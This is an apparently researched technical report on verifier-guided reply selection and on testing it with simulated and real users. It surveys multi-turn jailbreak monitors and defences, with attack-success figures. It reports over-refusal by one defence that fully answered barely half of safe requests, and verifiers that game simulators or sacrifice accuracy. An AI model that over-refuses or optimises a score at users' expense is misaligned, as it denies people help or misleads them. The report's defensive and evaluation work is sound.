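Another approach is to judge how much the replies have revealed. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) train a small monitor, TurnGate, to read each candidate reply before it is sent. TurnGate blocks the first reply that, combined with the earlier ones, would be enough to cause harm. In the rainfall course, that would be the line that completes the function. A monitor that sees only the student's questions cannot find this point, because the same questions are harmless if the assistant has answered them in general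 terms.

TurnGate needs a lot of training data: 8,000 hostile conversations with the first dangerous turn marked, and 8,000 benign ones on similar technical subjects. Training applies separate penalties for blocking too early, blocking too late and blocking a benign user, so a developer can set how much each mistake counts. Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate produces fewer needless refusals than monitors that ignore the model's replies. However, no monitor can distinguish a curious user from an attacker if their whole conversations are identical.

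*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare comparison of several defences on the same seven multi-turn attacks. Its method retrains the base model, so it is not strictly steering. Before each reply, the model lists signs of manipulation, makes the best case for an innocent reading and for a hostile one, scores both, and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline.

| Defence for Llama-3.1-8B | Attacks that succeeded | Sensitive but safe requests fully answered |
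|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Guard model reading the conversation | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| Neural barrier function | 50.6% | 87.5% |
| STAIR (retrained to reason about safety) | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

STAIR halved the success rate of attacks by refusing so often that it fully answered barely half of the safe requests. TRACE avoided this over-refusal, perhaps because its training included safe conversations on sensitive subjects. It wrote about 250 extra tokens per turn in benign conversations and 520 under attack. The share of turns in which it detected signs of manipulation rose from 4% at the first turn of an attack to 85% at the seventh, and stayed near zero in benign conversations. However, the safe requests in the table are again single prompts.

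*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) introduces the neural barrier function. It tracks the conversation through embeddings, predicts whether the next message will lead to an unsafe reply and filters the message before the base model reads it. This suits closed models, but the predictor has to learn from recorded attacks. In Miah and colleagues' test, the filter held two attacks to a 7.5% success rate, while two others succeeded more than 85% of the time. A developer should test such a filter on kinds of attack absent from its training data.

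Two more systems detect hostile intent separately from writing the reply. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), a moderator trained on human-labelled conversations warns the base model about hidden intent, which cut attack success by 51.2%. *HRGuard* (2026) adds up the risk of manipulation in a relationship across turns and intervenes when the total exceeds a threshold. Its main tests supplied the true labels of attacker and victim, so they measure its intervention policy but not its ability to tell the attacker from the victim.

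### Partial help as a third option

When the user's intent is uncertain, a model can give a partial answer or offer a safe alternative instead of fully answering or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) classifies the user's intent as benign, unclear or malicious, and scores helpfulness on a four-point scale that gives credit for both.

A similar scale would change which reply DCGS selects. Suppose a partial, safe answer gets half the helpfulness reward, so its total reward is 1.5 with a benign user and 1 with a hostile one. Its expected reward is then $1 + 0.5p$, which is higher than that of a refusal whenever the user might be benign. A full answer has an expected reward of $2p$, so it is the best choice only when $p$ exceeds two thirds.

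In the rainfall course, the assistant could give a partial answer by asking the student to explain the last line before it discusses the next one. This helps a student who wants to learn and gives away no code. The student's reply would also be better evidence of their intent than another request for a line.

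## Testing the system with simulated and real users

A steered assistant can perform poorly because its verifier ranks replies badly or because good rankings don't lead to better conversations. The cheapest approach is to test the verifier alone first, then whole conversations with simulated users, and only then a smaller number with real people. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent about $10,000 on 909 conversations between people and assistants, or $11 each, while a simulated conversation costs a few cents.

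### Testing the verifier alone

In the test set proposed earlier for the rainfall course, the reply labeled better in each pair is the one that succeeds more often in 50 simulated continuations. Some labels will be wrong by chance, so even a perfect verifier will not always agree with them. If the true success rates are 55% and 74%, 50 continuations of each reply put the two in the right order about 98% of the time. If the rates are 60% and 65%, they do so only about 70% of the time. The developer should therefore report the verifier's accuracy separately for pairs with large and small gaps in success rate.

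The next check compares the verifier's scores with outcomes in logged sessions, one turn at a time. If the scores are meant as probabilities, about 70% of the sessions in which the second reply scored 0.7 should end with passing code. Pooling all the turns can hide a serious weakness. Most verifiers can predict the outcome accurately at turn 7, when the student's code is nearly finished, but the same verifier may do no better than chance at turn 1, when a bad choice affects the rest of the session.

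The developer then lets the verifier choose replies and runs new continuations from them. In an invented example, the chosen replies' average score rises from 0.55 with one candidate to 0.66 with four and 0.75 with sixteen, while measured success goes from 55% to 62% and then 61%. Some gap between score and success is normal when selecting by a noisy score, but here sixteen candidates take four times as much compute as four without improving success, so the developer should stop at four.

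### Controls that isolate the verifier

The steered assistant may beat the base model in whole conversations for reasons other than the verifier, because it also uses more computation and may use different prompts.

| Control | What stays the same | What a lead over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the same N candidates | Prompts, number of candidates and, with an equal pause, the wait | The verifier's scores help |
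| A prompted judge choosing from the same N | Prompts and candidates | Training the verifier was worthwhile |
| One reply at equal token cost | Total computation | Selection uses tokens better than drafting and revising |
| One reply after longer reasoning | Roughly the total computation | Selection adds something that more thinking does not |

Testing a random choice among the candidates is useful when the system tells the base model to make them differ, as many systems do, because that instruction alone can change the results. If 55% of students pass with the plain base model, 58% with random choice and 63% with the verifier, only five of the eight percentage points gained come from the verifier's scores. When the candidates are independent, a random pick is equivalent to a single reply, so the extra test is redundant.

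Sixteen hints of 80 tokens use 1,280 tokens, plus the verifier's input. To match that total, the control can use the same number of tokens on a draft, a critique and a revision. The reasoning control is easy to run on models with adjustable reasoning effort, as in Belaire and colleagues' test with hostile users.

The simulator and the judge should be models that were not used to train the verifier, preferably from other model families. Changing the simulator can change the results more than adding a verifier does. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant on retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. This 8.9-point difference is twice TRAVER's gain with Llama.

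In *T1-BENCH*, Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested 12 assistants on customer-service tasks in 25 domains, with a Gemma 4 model playing every customer. Another Gemma 4 model had the highest success rate, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It may be better at these tasks, but the experiment cannot rule out that it benefited from talking to a closely related model.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

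Many of these tests follow tau-bench, the customer-service test discussed in earlier sections. It has 165 airline and retail tasks, and researchers usually run each one several times. At the end of each conversation, a program compares the company's database with the expected result.

Two measures summarise repeated attempts. Pass@k, introduced with TRAVER, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If $c$ of $m$ attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate is

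$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

averaged over the tasks. With an 80% chance of success on every attempt, at least one of four attempts succeeds 99.8% of the time ($1 - 0.2^4$), but all four succeed only 41% of the time ($0.8^4$).

The 41% figure holds only if all tasks are equally hard. If the assistant always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its average, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 80%. Real results lie between these two cases. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends tau-bench to a bank whose rules are spread over about 700 documents. With one search method, GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, succeeded on 24.7% of attempts and had a pass^4 of 13.4%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^4 would have been about 0.4%, so the model must have solved some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. Unlike an average, results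 for each task show a developer which tasks to investigate.

A live user gets one attempt, so the success rate on a single attempt, pass^1, is the main figure for a deployed assistant. Pass@4 is the success rate a perfect verifier could achieve by choosing among four finished conversations, but a student would have to sit through all four. It does not predict the success rate of selecting a reply at each turn, which can be higher because a bad hint can be discarded before the student reads it, or lower because the verifier has to score the hint before the outcome is known.

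Users and automatic scoring can also disagree about whether a conversation succeeded. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the customers in tau-bench and asked them afterwards how each conversation went. Of the conversations that the benchmark's scoring program marked as failures, participants judged 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as successes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some participants may have missed a wrong entry in the database, and the program may have rejected some valid solutions, so neither judgment can be assumed correct.

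Ratings by a language model are a poor substitute for testing with simulated or real users. The model can give nearly everything top marks, and such ratings cannot show whether a verifier helps. In Winata and colleagues' test, the judge gave GPT-5.4 an average of 4.81 out of 5 for helpfulness and 4.98 for coherence. Yet GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once in three attempts on only 37% of tasks, and all three times on 21%, when judged by a strict comparison with the required actions.

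### How many conversations the test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the test needs about

$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent conversations. For TRAVER's 35.1% and 39.3%, this comes to about 2,100 per arm. At $11 per conversation, two arms with real people would cost about $46,000.

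Conversations about the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they are not independent. Suppose a developer runs 21 conversations on each of 100 tasks, and 30% of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between tasks. For estimating one system's success rate on new tasks, these 2,100 conversations give only about as much precision as 300 independent ones ($2{,}100/(1 + 20 \times 0.3)$).

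Running both systems on the same tasks and comparing them task by task removes most of this problem. If the verifier helps equally on every task, about 1,450 conversations per system are enough. If it helps on some tasks and hurts on others, the developer needs to add new tasks, because repeating the old ones won't show how the effect varies across tasks.

Faulty simulated users also increase the number of conversations a test needs. If the simulator causes 10% of conversations to fail regardless of what the assistant does, a true difference of 4.2 points is measured as 3.8, and the test needs about 18% more conversations to detect it.

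### Simulated users who lose track of their goal

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often simulated users fail to follow their instructions. Its method, User Goal State Tracking, splits a simulated user's instructions into parts, such as "return item A", "prefer the cheapest flight" or "reveal little about yourself". After every turn, a language model updates the status of each part. The simulators failed on roughly 10–40% of the parts, depending on the model and the task.

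The team also read about 50 conversations and sorted the failures by type:

| Failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing parts of the goal | 33% | Returning both items instead of exchanging one |
| Contradicting the instructions | 23% | Inventing credit card details the user does not have |
| Ending at the wrong time | 21% | Leaving before the assistant answers |
| Running out of turns | 12% | Booking only some of the flights |
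| Getting stuck on one part | 11% | Insisting on something impossible |

Some of the measured failures are probably tracker errors. Its labels matched those of human annotators for 85.7% of statuses overall, but only 72.7% for rules about the user's behaviour. Once the tracker marks such a rule as broken, the mark stays for the rest of the conversation, so one wrong mark is enough to record a failure. Even so, putting the current status of the goal in the simulator's prompt raised the simulator's average success by up to 5.4 points, and further training raised it by up to 14.1 points.

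Newer simulators with tighter instructions can do much better. Shi and colleagues had two annotators check 194 conversations in which GPT-5.2 played the customer. Only four contained a mistake by the simulator that could have made a correct assistant fail. This standard is looser than Mehri and colleagues', since harmless mistakes do not count, but it is better suited to testing an assistant.

Shi and colleagues also point out that many simulators reveal things the user should not yet know. If the prompt describes the whole story, the simulator may mention the ending too early. Their own simulator follows conditional rules instead. For example, the customer mentions finding a lost card in a jacket pocket only after the assistant has frozen all three debit cards. In the rainfall course, a simulated student whose prompt contains the reference solution might mention the empty-list bug without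 any help. A developer can catch this by searching transcripts for facts the student could not have known at that point.

A simulated user that drifts from its instructions is most dangerous when the assistant's replies influence the drift. Mehri and colleagues give an example in which a simulated customer accepts a refund as store credit, against its instructions. A verifier trained on such customers could learn to favour offers of store credit, and would then score well in any test with the same simulator.

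### Simulated users who are too easy to help

Developers usually simulate a user by prompting a model trained to be an assistant. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that these simulated users still behave like assistants. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it does not know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, supplied an answer in 61% of cases. Prompted models also rarely ended a conversation where the real user had.

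Naous and colleagues then trained a small model, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 real conversations to write the user's side. When it replaced GPT-4o as the user, a GPT-4o assistant's success rate on coding and maths problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They regard the lower figure as more realistic, and they may be partly right. But UserLM-8b also gave the assistant less of the required information and often added demands that were not in the task, so the assistant may have failed some problems because it never received a necessary fact.

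Zhou and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test, because 451 people and 31 simulators did the same 165 tau-bench tasks with the same assistant, GPT-5.2. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% when GPT-4o simulated the user. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which compares simulations with 1,000 real conversations, likewise concludes that simulated users cause too little friction.

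Zhou and colleagues measured similarity to real users on a 100-point index. People compared with one another scored 92.7, the best simulator 76.0, GPT-4o 71.2 and UserLM-8b 62.0. Assistants did worse with models specially trained to simulate users than with people, which the team attributes to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions. A simulator can therefore make a test too hard for reasons unrelated to realism.

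Prompting for more human behaviour is not a simple fix either. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini with a description of how real customers behave, some features of its behaviour moved closer to people's, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Testing with both a prompted assistant and a trained user model is a practical compromise. If the verifier's lead holds with both, it probably does not depend on the peculiarities of one simulator, though real users may still respond differently.

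One simulator also cannot represent every kind of user. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, GPT-4o as the assistant completed 50.6% of tasks for US speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's predictions were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A verifier trained on simulated students could widen a gap in success rates between groups of students without changing the average much, so the course should compare results between groups.

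The same study found that simulations underestimated success on the hardest tasks. On tasks where all five simulated runs failed, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. Part of this gap is a statistical artefact of sorting tasks by only five runs, since a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time. Where the simulated success rate was 60%, people succeeded only 39.0% of the time, which is harder to explain as an artefact.

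### Ranking systems correctly

A developer comparing two versions of an assistant can use a simulator that is too easy, as long as it ranks the versions correctly. The evidence that simulators do this is mixed. Kendall's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, and when there are no ties, it can be converted into the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. *AutoSim* (2026) reports correlations of 0.65 to 0.91 between its simulator's rankings of search systems and the official ones, which means they agreed on roughly 83–96% of pairs. For systems that recommend products or films in conversation, *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) found that two simulators' rankings had correlations of only 0.37 and 0.14 with the ranking by real users' satisfaction. They agreed with users on about 68% and 57% of pairs, where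 guessing would give 50%. The difference between the two papers makes sense because official judges assess whether search results are relevant, which is easier to predict than a user's satisfaction.

SimulatorArena comes closest to the rainfall course, since half of its conversations are maths tutoring. Dou and colleagues had 107 people talk to nine assistants and rate them, then repeated the conversations with GPT-4o as the user. With a plain prompt, the correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing documents. Adding a profile of the user raised these figures to 0.77 and 0.70. For tutoring, the most useful profile details described how the person interacts, such as the length of their messages and whether they ask for clarification. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that, on the same conversations, specially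 trained simulators matched human ratings better than prompted ones did.

These correlations are probably higher than a developer would get with a new system. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the same conversation the simulator had to imitate, which a developer wouldn't have before the test. The correlations also compare averages over groups of conversations with assistants of very different quality, from Phi-3 to GPT-4o. These assistants are much easier to tell apart than two versions of one assistant, with and without a verifier.

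The outcomes of the real conversations also depended on the person. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant. In 35% of these pairs, only one person reached the right answer.

### Difficult users who still want the same thing

Ordinary simulators are too cooperative, so a developer should also test with difficult simulated users. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) describes a search for simulated users who make the assistant fail while their goal stays the same. The simulator, StressSim, tracks the goal, plans the user's next move and then writes the message. For each task, the software tries several sets of instructions for the planner, keeps the ones that cause the most failures and has a language model revise them. The simulated user might hold back a detail or keep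 returning to an unresolved point. The search penalises users who contradict themselves, obstruct the conversation or never provide the necessary information.

The table shows success on 50 retail tasks from tau-bench.

| Assistant | Ordinary user | Difficult user | Pass^4, ordinary user | Pass^4, difficult user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.8% | 24.0% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.2% | 27.2% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
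| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 10.0% |

With difficult users, neither GPT-5.4-nano nor Kimi K2.6 succeeded on any task in more than three of five attempts. Language models judged whether the users kept to their goals, and at least 90% of the retail conversations passed this check on the first try. The results include only conversations that passed.

These figures are close to the worst case, because the search adapts to each task and each assistant. Users selected to defeat a base model may be less effective against its steered version simply because the search never tested them on it. A fair comparison of the two versions runs a separate search against each, with the same budget.

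### Trials with real people

Turn-level selection has worked with real users, though the large trials had goals quite different from teaching. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes an early trial with Amazon Alexa users that compared six ways of choosing among candidate replies. Only about 200 users tried each method. Two of the methods received average ratings of 2.74 ± 0.21 and 2.84 ± 0.23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

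Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested their system on far more users in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. On Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters, a small verifier picked the best of four replies at each turn. The team trained it on users' behaviour, such as whether they kept talking or asked for a replacement reply. They tried three training targets, each on a separate group of new users, and compared these groups with one that had no verifier.

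| What the verifier predicts | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The target that produced the longest conversations brought back the fewest users of the three.

Irvine and colleagues also measured the effect of delay. Choosing from eight replies instead of four made conversations 6.9% longer, but an artificial two-second delay made them 6.1% shorter. If writing and scoring the extra replies takes two seconds, the delay cancels almost all of the gain.

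*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence, from three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. The assistants tried to change participants' opinions on political issues in conversations of up to ten turns. A version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations predicted how persuasive each candidate reply would be given the conversation so far, and the system sent the highest-scoring of 12 or 20 candidates.

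Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after the conversation, so the outcome did not depend on the verifier's own score. Selection moved opinions by an extra 2.32 percentage points with two Llama models, and the total effect for the smaller one rose from about 6 to 9 points. The average gain was only 0.63 points with models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the verifier less to choose from.

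Selection also lowered the share of accurate claims by the Llama models by 2.22 points, although nobody had trained the verifier to prefer false claims. A trial should therefore measure qualities that the verifier does not score. In the rainfall course, these would include whether hints are correct and whether students can solve a similar problem later without the assistant.

The course cannot recruit tens of thousands of students. With 300 per arm, it could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the main conclusions hold. If the small trial finds a difference in the opposite direction from the simulation, the developer should trust the simulation less, even if that difference is not statistically significant.

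### Diagnosing a disappointing result

When a test goes badly, the pattern of results often points to the cause. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test of a retrained model in which the most aggressive version earned 28% more "love" reactions but began ending conversations unnecessarily. Judged by reactions alone, it would have looked like the best version.

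| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of sent replies keep rising with more candidates, but success stalls or falls | Over-optimised score | Measure success at several values of N, and read the failed sessions with the highest scores |
| The lead is large with the training simulator and small with other simulators or people | Tricks that work only on that simulator | Test with another model family, and look for phrases that selection has made more common |
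| Sessions get longer, and the assistant asks for things the user has already said | Excessive clarifying questions, often learned from patient simulated users | Count questions and repeated requests, then test with terse or impatient users and a cost per turn |
| Replies get better ratings, but more users leave early | Delay | Compare with random choice at the same wait, and add the same delay to the base model |
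| Scores predict outcomes well, but selection brings no gain | The verifier recognises strong students instead of good replies | Test its ranking of replies to the same history |
| The verifier does no better than random choice, and the candidates look alike | Too little variety to choose from | Raise the temperature or vary the prompts, then repeat the random-choice control |
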